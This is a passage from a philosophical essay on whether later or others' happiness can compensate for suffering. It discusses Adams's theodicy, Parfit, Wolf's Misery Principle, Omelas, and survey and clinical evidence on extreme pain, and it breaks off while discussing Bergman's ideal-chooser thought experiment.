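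As a Christian, Adams wanted to know how a loving and all-powerful God could create people in a world where such things happen to them. She asks what it would take for a creator to be *good to* each person it creates, as distinct from being good at creating worlds. She would not quite describe this as a question about what the creator owes them, because she follows the medieval theologian Anselm in holding that God owes creatures nothing. She answers that God would have to give each person a life that is a great good to them on the whole, and would have to deal with any horrors within that same life.

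### Balancing off and defeat

In a 1968 address, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished two ways in which good can overcome evil. A good *balances off* an evil when the two are separate parts of a larger whole and their values partly or completely cancel out. Setting the woman's +70 against her −10 is balancing off. A whole *defeats* an evil when the evil is a part that helps make the whole good. Adams gives the example of an ugly patch of colour in a beautiful painting. Hanging a second beautiful painting beside the first would only balance off the patch's ugliness. The first painting defeats that ugliness, because the painting would be worse with the patch painted over.

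Defeat is possible only if the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Philosophers call such a whole an organic unity. *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil* discusses the objections that this idea is incoherent, that it leads to what critics call "evaluative schizophrenia", and that the usual examples don't support it. The paper concludes that none of these objections is a good reason to reject the idea.

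Timpe and Cobb (2017), in *Disability and the Theodicy of Defeat*, describe an example from Adams's later work. Two soldiers, Ralph and Sam, endure horrors together in the trenches and become lifelong close friends. They would not have enlisted if they had known how bad it would be, and they would never go through it again. But their friendship is one of the best things in their lives, and their experience in the trenches is part of what that friendship is, so they do not wish they had never been there. If each man had instead come home to a happy marriage unconnected to the war, the marriage might have balanced off the horrors without defeating them.

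Calling an evil "defeated" may seem to imply that it was not so bad. Stewart Sutherland raised a worry of this sort in his reply when Adams first presented her paper. She answered that a defeated evil is still horrendous and unjust, but its place in the person's life changes.

Adams gives two reasons why adding goods elsewhere in the world is not enough. The first is that these goods do not help the victim. Suppose a mother who had eaten her own baby learned that this had played a part in the best of all possible worlds. Adams asks whether knowing this would remove her reason to wish she had never been born. Similarly, a prisoner who broke under torture and betrayed his friends would get nothing from learning that someone was now torturing the torturer. The second reason is that such explanations make the creator look worse, because a God who allowed horrors to improve the world as a whole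 would seem indifferent to the people in it.

She also imagines people deciding whether to enter a world as human beings without knowing whose life they will get. She says that, if rational, they would refuse any world in which an all-powerful manager leaves horrors undefeated in the lives of those who suffer them. This very cautious verdict may be right where horrors are common, but people already alive accept small risks of horror for modest benefits, as when they drive with their children in the car.

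Even within one life, Adams prefers defeat to balancing off, because people look for meaning in what happens to them. Someone whose later happiness was great enough might say that her life had been good on balance, yet still regard the horror as a part of it that only took something away. In the earlier paper, though, Adams says that face-to-face intimacy with God would be so great a good that it would "engulf" any horror, in something like Chisholm's sense of balancing off, and that this would be enough to make the person's life a great good. She treats defeat as a further step, which a God who respected persons would take. In the later writings that Timpe and Cobb quote, she makes defeat part of what it means for God to be good to someone at all.

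She is much less hopeful about ordinary goods. In her view, no combination of friendship, music, love and success can balance off a horror, let alone defeat it. Earthly goods are *incommensurate* with horrors, which means that no quantity of them is enough to offset one.

### What God could do

Adams thinks that God is a good of another order altogether, so a horror could become part of something good enough to defeat it if it became part of the sufferer's relationship with God. She suggests three ways this might happen. Christians believe that God suffered a horrendous death in Christ, so a victim's suffering could give her something in common with God, somewhat as the trenches did for Ralph and Sam. God might also thank her for what she suffered. The medieval mystic Julian of Norwich described God thanking the souls in heaven for what they had suffered in their youth, and the souls feeling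 a joy greater than all human pain could have earned. Finally, intense suffering might be an obscure glimpse of God's inner life. If so, people who came to see God clearly after death would recognise the glimpse for what it was, and would not wish any such encounter out of their lives.

The victim has to see for herself how her suffering is connected to some great good. The connection alone would give her suffering what Adams calls objective meaning, but if she didn't know about it, she would have no more reason than before to be glad of her life. In the 2002 reply, Adams therefore says that God must share in horrors, must heal the people they have broken and teach them to find some of the meaning in what happened, and must then move them to a place where nothing like it can happen again. Most of this would have to take place after death.

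None of this explains why God allows horrors, and Adams doesn't claim that it does. She compares us to a two-year-old who needs heart surgery. The child can't understand why his mother lets the doctors hurt him, but he can be sure of her love because she stays with him throughout.

### Objections to compensating for horrors

Adams finds it morally repellent to justify horrors as necessary for some greater good. In *Ignorance, Instrumentality, Compensation, and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (2013) notes that believers and unbelievers often share the assumption that God could be justified in permitting evils only if they were necessary for a great enough good, or for preventing something at least as bad. She offers compensation instead. According to Gleeson (2015), in *On Letting Go of Theodicy*, Adams's criticisms of other views also defeat her own.

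Adams could be accused of doing what she blames other philosophers for, which is turning away from what we already know about horrors to speculate about unknown ways in which everything might make sense. She appeals to a time after death when victims will stop wishing that the horror had never happened. The mother in her example does wish this now, and we may think she fully understands what happened to her. Compensating victims can also be compared to the payments made by Hayenhjelm's bully, which never made the mistreatment acceptable.

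Gleeson adds that the mother of the two-year-old has to choose between the surgery and her child's death. A God deciding whether to create a world faced no such choice, because creating no world, or a world with only plants, would not have been evil. Adams can reply that she never claimed to know God's reasons. But her surgery example makes it easier to trust God only because we know the mother's reason and know that it is good.

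The example of the soldiers also doesn't settle whether their friendship made up for the war. People are often unwilling to wish away a bad thing when something they now love depends on it. A man may be glad he had a miserable first marriage because without it his daughter would not exist. He needn't think that the misery had any value, or even that his life went better because of it. Ralph and Sam may be attached to the trenches in the same way, in which case their attitude is evidence only of how much they value each other.

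A simpler difficulty, for readers who don't believe in an afterlife, is that some people die before any later good can reach them. Ralph and Sam came home, but if a shell had killed Sam on the day they met, he would have had the horror and none of the friendship. Someone who dies in a famine or a death camp has no later life for the experience to become part of, and on Adams's account those horrors are defeated only if God defeats them. She accepts this, and counts it in favour of Christianity that it can show how such a person's life might still be worth living. That is a reason to hope that Christianity is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

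Someone could accept Adams's account of horrors and leave out God. Horrors would then be evils that nothing we know of can make up for, which comes close to the threshold view. But this depends on the claim that earthly goods are incommensurate with horrors, which Adams supports mainly by stating her conviction and giving examples. Her later example counts against the claim, because an ordinary human friendship defeats the horror for Ralph and Sam. If she describes them correctly, earthly goods can defeat at least some horrors when people survive and are lucky. It would follow that a great many horrors go uncompensated, but not that nothing could compensate for them.

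### The infant again

Adams's horrors are a small class, whereas Schopenhauer's barrier separates any two moments and so covers every pain that is not accompanied by some good at the same time. The case of the infant shows that her horrors are not simply the most severe of the pains his barrier covers.

Simmons thinks compensation fails most clearly in infancy, because a baby has no concern for its future. Andrew Chignell draws almost the opposite conclusion. In *The problem of infant suffering* (1998), he argues that babies who suffer and die are not the sort of beings whose suffering God can or must redeem. In *Infant suffering revisited* (2001), he adds that such suffering is not horrendous in the technical sense, so a good God need only balance it off. This makes some sense if horrors do their damage by destroying the meaning of a life for the person living it, since a newborn has no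 picture of its life for the pain to destroy.

In *‘Balancing out’ infant torture and death* (2001), Nathan Nobis replied that every good Chignell proposes for this purpose is incoherent, metaphysically dubious or morally objectionable. Adams would probably say that most infants can suffer horrors, since she thinks horrors can happen to potential makers of meaning as well as actual ones. The only exception she makes is for human beings with severe brain deficiencies. Timpe and Cobb would drop that exception, since God might heal such people after death. They also think God must defeat any suffering that could ruin a person's sense of the value of her life, including the suffering that some disabilities cause.

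If Chignell is right, a creator has to do less to make up for the infant's four days than for the lorry driver's accident, although the infant may have been in far worse pain. This is a strange result if we began by worrying about agony. It follows from measuring an evil by what it does to a person's understanding of her life. A newborn has no such understanding, but that doesn't make its pain any easier to bear.

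## Whether one being's happiness can make up for another's suffering

Since the infant had no later life, only the good in other people's lives, such as its younger sister's happiness, could make up for its agony. The Claim about Compensation, which Parfit discusses in *Reasons and Persons*, seems to rule this out. The claim is that benefits to one person cannot compensate someone else for a burden.

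Parfit thinks we cannot deny that a benefit to one person fails to compensate another for their suffering, and if "compensate" means "repay", he is clearly right. Karhu's *Non-Compensable Harms* mentions people who have spent most of their lives in prison on a wrongful conviction. A state may be able to do little for such a man, but paying a stranger instead would do nothing for him, however large the sum.

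Parfit makes an exception for benefits to people we love, which can compensate us, but Wolf leaves this out when he quotes the claim. For example, a father may feel that his daughter's recovery makes up for a hard year. The exception does not cover strangers, or the infant, who died before its sister was born.

A utilitarian can accept all of this and still say that the sister's happiness outweighs the infant's suffering. Parfit says that a benefit *factually* outweighs a burden if it is greater, and *morally* outweighs it if we ought to provide the benefit even if that leaves the burden in place. Utilitarians think that the greater of the two also matters more, whoever receives it, so they hold that the infant's suffering can be compensated in the wider sense that the outcome is good on the whole, although the infant gets nothing in return.

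According to Parfit, philosophers often confuse compensating for suffering with outweighing it. Ralph Barton Perry wrote that the happiness of a million people utterly fails to compensate for the torture of one. Parfit agrees, because the person being tortured receives none of that happiness. But he thinks Perry was wrong to conclude from this, without another premise, that the happiness could not outweigh the torture.

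### The separateness of persons

Many philosophers base this premise on the fact that people live separate lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that seeking the greatest sum of good within one life affects only one person, while seeking it across several lives affects different people, and many think it wrong to ignore that. John Rawls objected that utilitarians choose for a whole society the way one person chooses for himself. Robert Nozick, quoted in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, wrote that someone used for another's benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

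Parfit uses the name "Objection to Balancing" for the view that *mere* benefits to others can never morally outweigh a person's burden. The word "mere" allows for taxing the rich to help the poor, since justice may require that. The objection rules out burdening someone only because others would gain more than that person loses.

Utilitarians reply that the people who would gain are separate individuals too, each with only one life. This is a good answer when a surgeon must choose between two patients, but it is less convincing when the people who would gain are already well off or will never exist unless somebody creates them.

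Thomas Nagel gives another reply in an essay collected in *Reading Nozick* (1981). He says that balancing across lives does not require the "silly idea" of a society that has experiences of its own. It is enough to believe, for instance, that it is better for ten people to benefit than for one, and worse for ten people to be harmed than for one. Most people believe this. But Nagel's examples compare benefits with benefits and harms with harms, so someone can accept them all and still deny that any number of benefits makes up for a harm.

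The appeal to the separateness of persons also seems either to rule out too much or to explain too little. In its simplest form, the Objection to Balancing applies to small burdens as well as large ones, so no benefit to other people could outweigh even a stubbed toe. Parfit notes that some versions apply only to great burdens, which is more plausible and close to the threshold view. But a person with a stubbed toe is just as separate from everyone else as a person being tortured, so separateness cannot explain why benefits to others could outweigh the stubbed toe but not the torture. It also gives no reason to think that happiness compensates for another person's suffering less well than relief from pain does. If we may not balance one man's agony against a crowd's enjoyment because they are different people, it is unclear why we may balance it against relieving the crowd's headaches.

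Parfit tries to weaken the objection by arguing that the divisions between lives are less deep than people assume. He thinks a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological continuity, much as a nation's existence consists in its citizens living together on its territory. When we relieve suffering, we don't try to even things out between nations by asking which suffered more in earlier centuries. Parfit suggests that we might come to think about separate lives similarly and simply relieve as much suffering as we can.

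He admits that the same theory could support a different conclusion. Someone might think that later benefits can compensate a person for earlier burdens only if identity is a deep further fact beyond these continuities. If there is no such fact, nobody is ever compensated for past suffering, even within their own life. Goods could compensate only for burdens felt at the same time, as when a mountain view makes up for the freezing wind on a climber's face. This is very close to Schopenhauer's argument from time. Fairness would then require comparing momentary experiences instead of whole lives, and dealing with the worst experiences first.

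Parfit says that accepting and rejecting this conclusion are both defensible. He finds it plausible that relieving suffering should count for more than ordinary utilitarians think, but not that it should have absolute priority. In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) argues that Parfit's theory of identity does not undermine the moral importance of separate persons. Even if Steuwer is wrong, Parfit claims only that his theory makes utilitarianism more plausible, so the theory doesn't settle whether the sister's happiness can outweigh the infant's pain.

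### Wolf's two policies

Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, applies the idea behind the Claim about Compensation to choices between populations. He imagines that six billion people are miserable and destitute through no fault of their own, and that only two policies are possible. Policy A would give all of them quite good lives, with plenty of chances to do something worthwhile. Policy B would leave them as they are and add a great many new people with blissfully happy lives. Nobody else will ever exist, and the choice has no other effects that matter.

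With some invented numbers, the policies might compare like this:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Six billion existing people | +50 each | −30 each |
| Ten billion new people | never exist | +100 each |
| Total welfare | +300 billion | +820 billion |
| Average welfare | +50 | about +51 |

Policy B scores higher on both the total and the average. On some theories, possible or future people count for less, or each extra happy person adds less value than the one before. Wolf points out that we can still set up the case so that Policy B comes out ahead, if necessary by making the new people more numerous or happier.

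Wolf thinks, as many people do, that choosing Policy B would be a moral mistake. To explain why, he suggests a Misery Principle, under which we should relieve people's suffering when we can, rather than respond by creating happy people to counterbalance it. He quotes Sissy Jupe, a schoolgirl in Charles Dickens's *Hard Times*, whose teacher wants her to be impressed that so few people starve in a town of a million. She says it must be "just as hard upon those who were starved", however many others there are.

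A utilitarian would agree with Sissy, because her remark is about how bad starvation is for the starving. Wolf recognises that Parfit meant literal compensation, and calls his own principle a cousin of Parfit's claim. But he explains why Policy B is worse by saying that the new people do not compensate for the existing misery. That is true in the literal sense, but his conclusion requires it to be true in the wider sense. So the main support for the Misery Principle is our reaction to the two policies.

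That reaction is strong, and Wolf is willing to reject many theories to respect it. The principle rules out total utilitarianism, average utilitarianism (on which the best population has the highest average welfare) and "number-dampened" views, on which extra people add less and less value as the population grows. It also conflicts with theories defended by Henry Sidgwick, R. M. Hare, Kenneth Arrow, John Broome, Yew-Kwang Ng, Partha Dasgupta, Nick Fotion and Stuart Rachels. Wolf calls this list daunting, but replies that every theory of population has seriously counterintuitive results, so much depends on which intuition one decides to keep. He admits that his choice may reveal more about him than about the truth.

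But this reaction has more than one possible explanation, because the policies differ in two respects. Policy A relieves misery while Policy B adds happiness, and Policy A helps existing people while Policy B creates new ones. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people will prefer Policy A even if they think happiness can compensate for any suffering among existing people. To separate the two explanations, we could suppose that Policy B would instead make ten billion existing, mildly contented people blissful. Many would still choose Policy A. If they would choose it however many people Policy B helped, and even if Policy A helped only one miserable person, then their choice does not depend on Policy B creating new people.

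### Wolf's alternative to commensurabilism

Wolf blames the widespread assumption, which he calls *commensurabilism*, that happiness and misery can balance each other out in one total. He thinks utilitarians usually take this for granted. John Stuart Mill, for example, wrote that actions are right to the extent that they tend to promote happiness, which he defined as pleasure and the absence of pain. Wolf objects that Mill gives two commands, to promote happiness and to reduce misery, without saying what to do when they conflict.

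The command to promote happiness and the command to reduce misery have different implications. We can never finish promoting happiness, because there could always be more of it, but we would have finished reducing misery if nobody were miserable. The command to promote happiness can require us to ignore miserable people if the well-off would gain more happiness from our help. It also gives us a reason to create happy people, whereas the command to reduce misery only requires us to help those who are badly off.

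Wolf follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who objected to treating degrees of pain as negative degrees of pleasure. Popper wrote that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, and "especially not one man's pain by another ...". He thought it worse when the pleasure goes to someone else, but he also denied that a man's pleasure could outweigh his own pain. He also thought that suffering calls directly for help, and that there is no similar call to make a man happier if he is already doing well.

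Vinding (2020), in *Suffering and happiness*, similarly argues that reducing suffering and increasing happiness lie along two different dimensions. He cites Adam Shriver, who argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are different kinds of experience, not opposite ends of one scale. If so, it would be risky to assume that what is true of one is true of the other. But people often compare very different things, such as time and money, so even if pleasure and pain differ in kind, enough pleasure might still make up for a pain.

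Vinding also notes that if happiness and suffering can cancel out and nothing else matters, it may follow that killing everyone alive, however painfully, would be right as long as enough sufficiently happy beings replaced them. Such a replacement is worse than Policy B, which leaves people in misery but does not torture or kill anyone. A commensurabilist can avoid that conclusion by adding rules against killing, but those rules do not explain why Policy B seems wrong.

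In place of commensurabilism, Wolf proposes two principles:

1. Actions that reduce misery are obligatory, unless some other moral consideration is more important.
2. Actions that increase well-being are good, and better the more they increase it, but they are not obligatory.

This fits much of ordinary morality. People don't blame you for failing to make a well-off neighbour happier, but they may well blame you for leaving him hurt in the road.

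Wolf ranks outcomes first by how much ill-being they contain, and compares their well-being only when their ill-being is equal. This gives misery lexical priority, so no number of blissful people could make up for even one more miserable person. Policy A therefore ranks higher at the first step, whatever numbers we put in the table. Happiness still has value on this view. If there were no way to help the six billion, adding the blissful people would make the world better, because the misery would be the same either way.

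Wolf's ranking goes well beyond the Misery Principle, which says only that we should relieve misery where we can instead of adding happy people. It also goes beyond the threshold view, because Wolf accepts that no amount of well-being can compensate for *any* increase in ill-being, even one much milder than torture.

Wolf acknowledges the other troubling implications of his view. An empty world would contain no ill-being, so no world could rank above it at the first step. It would be better than any world in which even one person has a slightly bad life, including the actual world. He is therefore committed to what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion, that a future would be worse than no future at all if it contained one wretched life for every ten billion lives that are worth living but not very good. Wolf does not find this especially absurd, because he thinks happiness matters to the people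 who have it and is not something we should accumulate for its own sake. Like Popper, he also thinks other values matter, including a prohibition on murder, so we cannot decide what to do from the ranking alone.

The ranking also fails to rule out Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, on which an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. If nobody in either population is badly off, Wolf's first step doesn't rank one above the other. He tries to make the conclusion less repugnant by setting a high standard for a life barely worth living. It must be good enough that concern for the child's welfare would give nobody a reason not to conceive the child. A life of "muzak and potatoes" doesn't meet this standard, and Wolf thinks we would have some obligation to improve it.

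This makes the enormous population more attractive, but it makes the rest of his theory harder to accept. If a dull life is a bad life, then it counts as ill-being, and no amount of happiness can compensate for adding one. The priority of misery looks obvious when six billion people are destitute, but not when one person is rather bored.

### One victim and a happy world

Some well-known stories are about whether one victim's suffering could be too much to accept in exchange for the happiness of many. In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to build a world where everyone was finally happy if he had to torture one small child to do it. Alyosha says he would not. The philosopher William James imagined millions of people enjoying permanent happiness on condition that a lost soul at the far edge of the universe lives in lonely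 torture. He wrote that we might feel an impulse to seize the happiness, but would immediately feel how hideous it would be to enjoy it as the result of such a bargain.

James's example inspired Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". Omelas is a beautiful and joyful city, but a child is locked in a room beneath one of its buildings. The child is starving, covered in sores and sitting in its own excrement. It used to scream for help at night but now mostly whines. If anyone rescued it, the city's happiness would end that same day. The citizens know this, and most of them learn to live with it. A few walk out of the city alone and never come back.

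The political theorist Mayerfeld takes James's case to show that no amount of happiness outweighs such suffering. One objection is that we are reacting to the victim's being used for the happiness of others. According to Mogensen, Mayerfeld replies that he still judges the case the same way when the suffering is not a means to anyone's happiness.

Mogensen does not share that judgement. He thinks readers sympathise with the people who leave Omelas because the city wrongs the child and readers would not want to be complicit. We can condemn the citizens without deciding whether it would be better if neither the city nor the child existed. His reading also explains why people walk away. Leaving does not help the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong than as an attempt to improve the world.

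Mogensen then changes the story. The child now lives in a far-off country and Omelas does not depend on her suffering, but the effort to rescue her would destroy the city's happiness. He no longer has the same reaction, and it isn't obvious to him that the city's happiness is too little to justify letting her suffering continue.

The original stories fit his reading well. Alyosha has to decide whether to torture a child, and James calls it hideous to enjoy happiness that one has deliberately accepted on such terms. The reading also fits cases where the harm is much smaller. Suppose that Omelas depended on humiliating one child in public for an hour each year. Many readers would still object, and some would still leave, although few would say that no amount of happiness could compensate for that hour. If people react this way even when the suffering is fairly mild, extreme suffering cannot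 fully explain their reaction.

But Mogensen's reading does not explain why Mayerfeld's judgement stays the same when nobody uses the victim. It also explains little about the case of the infant. Many people feel that its sister's happiness does nothing to make its death acceptable, and they cannot be responding to complicity in a wrong, because the infant's disease was nobody's fault. Mayerfeld can say they correctly see that nothing outweighs such agony. Parfit's distinction suggests a more modest explanation, which is that they see that nothing compensated the infant, and a utilitarian could feel this as strongly as anyone.

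In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding objects that the child in Omelas is far from the worst case. People have suffered much worse than isolation and near-starvation, and the threshold beyond which happiness cannot compensate for suffering might lie among those worse cases. This is a fair defence of the threshold view, but it weakens Omelas as evidence for it. If the child's suffering is below the threshold, our horror at the story is not a response to suffering that nothing could compensate for.

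Vinding also criticises the story of the far-off child. To rescue her, someone has to destroy a flourishing city, and we might object to that even if we thought no amount of happiness could outweigh her misery. We may also prefer to leave things as they are. Vinding suggests starting from a world with no beings in it and asking whether it would be better to create both the happy city and the suffering child, or neither.

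This removes the destruction but brings back the problem that Mogensen was trying to remove, because whoever creates the child is responsible for what happens to her. It might be better to imagine a case in which we play no part. Suppose astronomers discover that a distant planet was once home to a happy civilisation, and that one child there died in agony from a disease that nobody caused or could treat. Would it have been better if the planet had always been lifeless? Someone who says yes, however large and happy the civilisation was, is not worried about complicity or about destroying anything. That answer is much harder to give than a refusal to live in Omelas, but it would be much better evidence for Mayerfeld's view.

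## Testimony, surveys and the choice between agony and bliss

If the child in Omelas suffers too little to test the threshold view, the view's defenders have to say what kind of suffering would test it. They usually name certain illnesses, or torture. A high pain score doesn't show that an illness belongs in this category, because both sides agree that some pain is terrible. It would help more to know whether people who have lived through such suffering think anything could make up for it. Survivors' reports support both answers.

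### Cluster headache

Cluster headache causes attacks of pain in and around one eye. *Cluster headache suicidality* (Van Obberghen, Fabre and Lanteri-Minet, 2025) reports that an untreated attack lasts between fifteen minutes and three hours, and that a patient may have eight in a day. The clinical guideline *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache* opens with the words of a patient called Thomas, who compares an attack to having a knife driven into the eye and twisted for hours.

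*Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (2021) surveyed 1,604 people with the disorder, who rated the pain of an attack from 0 to 10 and then rated any other painful conditions they had experienced. Cluster headache averaged 9.7, labour 7.2, pancreatitis 7.0 and kidney stones 6.9. About 72% of respondents rated an attack 10. The comparison with labour is better than most because everyone who rated both had experienced both. But if people set the top of the scale at the worst pain they have known, nearly everyone with this disorder will rate an attack close to 10. The scale also stops at 10, so it can't show whether an attack is somewhat worse than childbirth or a hundred times worse.

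Van Obberghen and colleagues also report a Korean study in which 175 patients said whether they had ever thought it would be better to die. About 64% had thought so during an attack, but only 4% between attacks. None of the 54 patients who answered for the pain-free periods between bouts had thought so during those periods.

It is unclear which of these judgements should count. During an attack, a person knows exactly how bad the pain is but can hardly attend to anything else, including whatever might make up for it. A week later, the same person can think about both but has to rely on a faded memory of the pain. The wish to die may also be only a wish for the pain to stop. A total utilitarian can agree that an hour of this pain is far worse than an hour of nothing and still think that later happiness could compensate for it.

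Between attacks, the patients know what an attack is like and expect more of them, yet nearly all seem to prefer a future with both attacks and good things to no future. This is some evidence against the threshold view, but it is weaker than it looks, because people also stay alive out of fear of death or for the sake of their families.

The disorder's nickname, "suicide headache", may exaggerate the danger. In the studies that Van Obberghen and colleagues reviewed, about 45% of patients recruited through specialist clinics or patients' associations had had suicidal thoughts, compared with 5% in health registers. They conclude that the overall risk does not appear higher than in the general population. But registers miss thoughts that patients never mention to a doctor, and specialist clinics see the worst cases, so neither figure describes the typical patient very well.

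### Akathisia and torture

Some of the worst suffering is not pain in the ordinary sense. Akathisia is a restlessness, usually a side effect of antipsychotic drugs, that can make it impossible to sit or stand still. *Drug Efficacy in the Treatment of Antipsychotic-Induced Akathisia* reports that it affects 14% to 35% of patients taking these drugs. It seems unlikely that so many of them are in agony, but some clearly are. In *Akathisia*, published on the advocacy website Mad in America, a survivor describes "one of the most hellish experiences on earth". The survivor wrote at least five suicide letters and, when it was time to feed the dog, wondered who would look after it. Cheng, Park and Hernstadt, in their own paper titled *Akathisia*, describe a man of 38 who attempted suicide soon after a new drug gave him the condition. His restlessness and suicidal thoughts went away after a change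 of medication.

Torture survivors have often had years to think about what happened to them. *Iranian and Iraqi torture survivors in Finland and Sweden* (Garoff, Tinghög and colleagues, 2021) covers 278 men in Finland, about 35% of whom reported torture, and 267 in Sweden, about 27% of whom did. On many measures the tortured men fared worst, followed by men with other traumatic experiences and then men with none. The survivors had more severe anxiety and depression, poorer quality of life and more loneliness. The groups did not differ in employment. Fewer than half of the men invited took part, so the study may have missed some of the worst off.

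Research on former prisoners of war is more hopeful. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Graying of Trauma* describes research on Americans captured in Vietnam. Torture seriously harmed their mental health just after the war, but physical mistreatment also led them to view their military experience more positively later on. Psychological torture had no such effect. *Posttraumatic growth in former Vietnam prisoners of war* (2008) reports on thirty former prisoners, whom clinicians assessed at an average age of about 67. The men reported moderate "posttraumatic growth", meaning changes for the better that people trace to a terrible experience. They most often mentioned appreciating life more and feeling stronger. Such growth can coexist with continuing distress. According to *Posttraumatic stress disorder and posttraumatic growth among Israeli ex-POWs*, former prisoners showed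 both more growth and more post-traumatic stress than other combat veterans.

So torture survivors do not always judge their later lives to be bad. But the threshold view doesn't imply that they would, if it is about episodes rather than whole lives. A man may think his life has been good, and even that captivity taught him to value it, while denying that anything made up for his worst week in the cell. Adams's two soldiers did not wish the trenches out of their lives, but they would never have gone through them again. The growth studies measure something like whether survivors wish the experience away, whereas the dispute about compensation is closer to whether they would go through it again. The studies also leave out the men who died in captivity or killed themselves afterwards.

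### How much happiness people ask for

Psychologists have asked members of the public, few of whom are likely to have experienced torture, to weigh agony against bliss. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine a world of a thousand people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love while the others always felt as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. A second group imagined a world where everyone had both kinds of experience, and said what percentage of the time people would have to be happy. Their average answer was 75%. The two groups totalled 474 people.

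If participants had thought that happiness can compensate for suffering within a life but not between lives, the first figure should have been much higher than the second. The separateness of persons seems to have made no difference to them, at least when they were only judging a world, not deciding what to do to anyone.

Anyone who thought that no happiness could compensate for torture should have answered 100%. Given the averages and how widely the answers varied, at most about a third of participants in either group did so, and the true share may be much smaller.

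In a second study, 356 people saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild unhappiness at −1 and very mild happiness at +1. Each of four groups considered a different mixture of happiness and suffering. The last column gives the percentage at which the two would balance if we treated the numbers as ordinary amounts.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Balance on the scale |
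|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

People asked for more happiness when the suffering was extreme, as we would expect. But in the second row, the average participant thought that four or five people who feel slightly better than neutral were about enough to make up for one person in the worst agony imaginable. On the scale they had just read, it would take a hundred. In the third row, they asked for far more happiness than the scale requires. Perhaps most participants started from a figure well above half and adjusted it a little. Whatever the reason, their answers are a poor guide to how much bliss it takes to make up for agony.

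In a third study, Caviola and colleagues told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the people experiencing them would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. On average, participants still wanted about 62% of people to be happy, or happiness to take up about 60% of the time. But the most common answer was 51%, and more than a third answered 50% or 51%. Many people therefore give suffering some extra weight, but on average they count it only about one and a half times as much as happiness.

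The answers also depend heavily on the form of the question. In one of the team's pilot studies, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a world in which ten people generally suffered. The median participant wanted a thousand happy people in it, a ratio of a hundred to one. Caviola and colleagues also describe a much smaller pilot by Rozin and Royzman, in which fourteen people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. It would also give similarly intense pleasure either to one other person for ten minutes or to ten others for a minute each. Everyone refused to press it. When the researchers asked how many people would have to receive the pleasure, all but one said that no number would be enough.

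This is weak evidence for the threshold view, because the pain lasted only a minute and nobody called it the worst imaginable. Participants may simply have been refusing to hurt someone, as Mogensen's reading of Omelas would predict. If people naturally say "no number is enough" even about a minute of pain, the same answer about torture doesn't tell us much.

Caviola and colleagues asked people how much better or worse it would be to add one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person to a world of neutral people. In their answers, the extra weight on suffering disappeared. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, Bruers has only weak confidence in that result and expects such judgements to depend on which other populations one could choose.

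*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry found in these studies to the World Happiness Report, which compares how people in different countries rate their lives, and gets a negative total for the world. The ratio ranges from one and a half to a hundred depending on what people imagine and how they answer, so it's hard to see which value belongs in that calculation. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* more cautiously calls the finding a "weak asymmetry". In *The psychology of population ethics*, a member of the research team says that the project was mainly meant to describe people's views, and warns against simply accepting them.

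### Bergman's ideal chooser

In October 2025 Aaron Bergman, who accepts most of total utilitarianism, proposed that utilitarians test on themselves its claim that enough happiness can compensate for any suffering. He asks them to imagine that they reason without error, know exactly what every possible experience would feel like, care only about their own pleasure and suffering, and will live the life of everyone who will ever exist. Someone then offers them seventy years of the worst conceivable torture, followed by as much happiness as they like. The torture would be like being boiled alive, slowly suffocating and watching one's child fall to his death, all at once, with none of the relief that the body sometimes provides. Love, awe and unfathomable bliss would follow until the end of the universe.

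Bergman would refuse, and he doesn't think being perfectly rational would change his mind. He also imagines having accepted and being asked afterwards whether it was worth it. He expects he would say it was a terrible mistake.

The utilitarians Bergman has in mind add up everyone's happiness and suffering and give no one's experiences special weight. A selfish chooser who was going to have all those experiences would care about the same total, which is why the refusal is supposed to matter to these utilitarians. On their theory, the best outcome is the one that is best for this chooser. If the chooser would rather have neither the torture nor the bliss, a world with neither must be better than a world with both, however much bliss there is. Nobody can object that the happiness goes to the wrong person, because one being has all the experiences.

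Bergman calls this an intuition pump, not a proof. He would be largely satisfied if an opponent followed the whole argument and then said they would personally accept a lifetime of being boiled alive in exchange for enough happiness. He thinks the two sides should be arguing about whether they would accept this trade.

But a reader's choice may differ from the ideal chooser's. Bergman replies that if you would refuse but think the ideal chooser would accept, you must believe that your biases survive a thought experiment designed to remove them. They might well survive, because the experiment gives perfect knowledge of agony and bliss only to an imaginary person, and the reader who has to guess that person's choice knows no more than before. The chooser also cares about pleasure and suffering exactly as much as they matter, so anyone who already thinks that enough bliss matters more than the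 torture will expect the chooser to accept.

### Tsai's replies

Bruce Tsai, a friend who commented on Bergman's drafts, thinks the ideal chooser should take the offer. Tsai also points out that people's answers may change with details that shouldn't matter if nothing can compensate for the torture. They might accept seventy minutes of it but refuse seventy years. Some might be more willing to suffer if other people could have the bliss afterwards.

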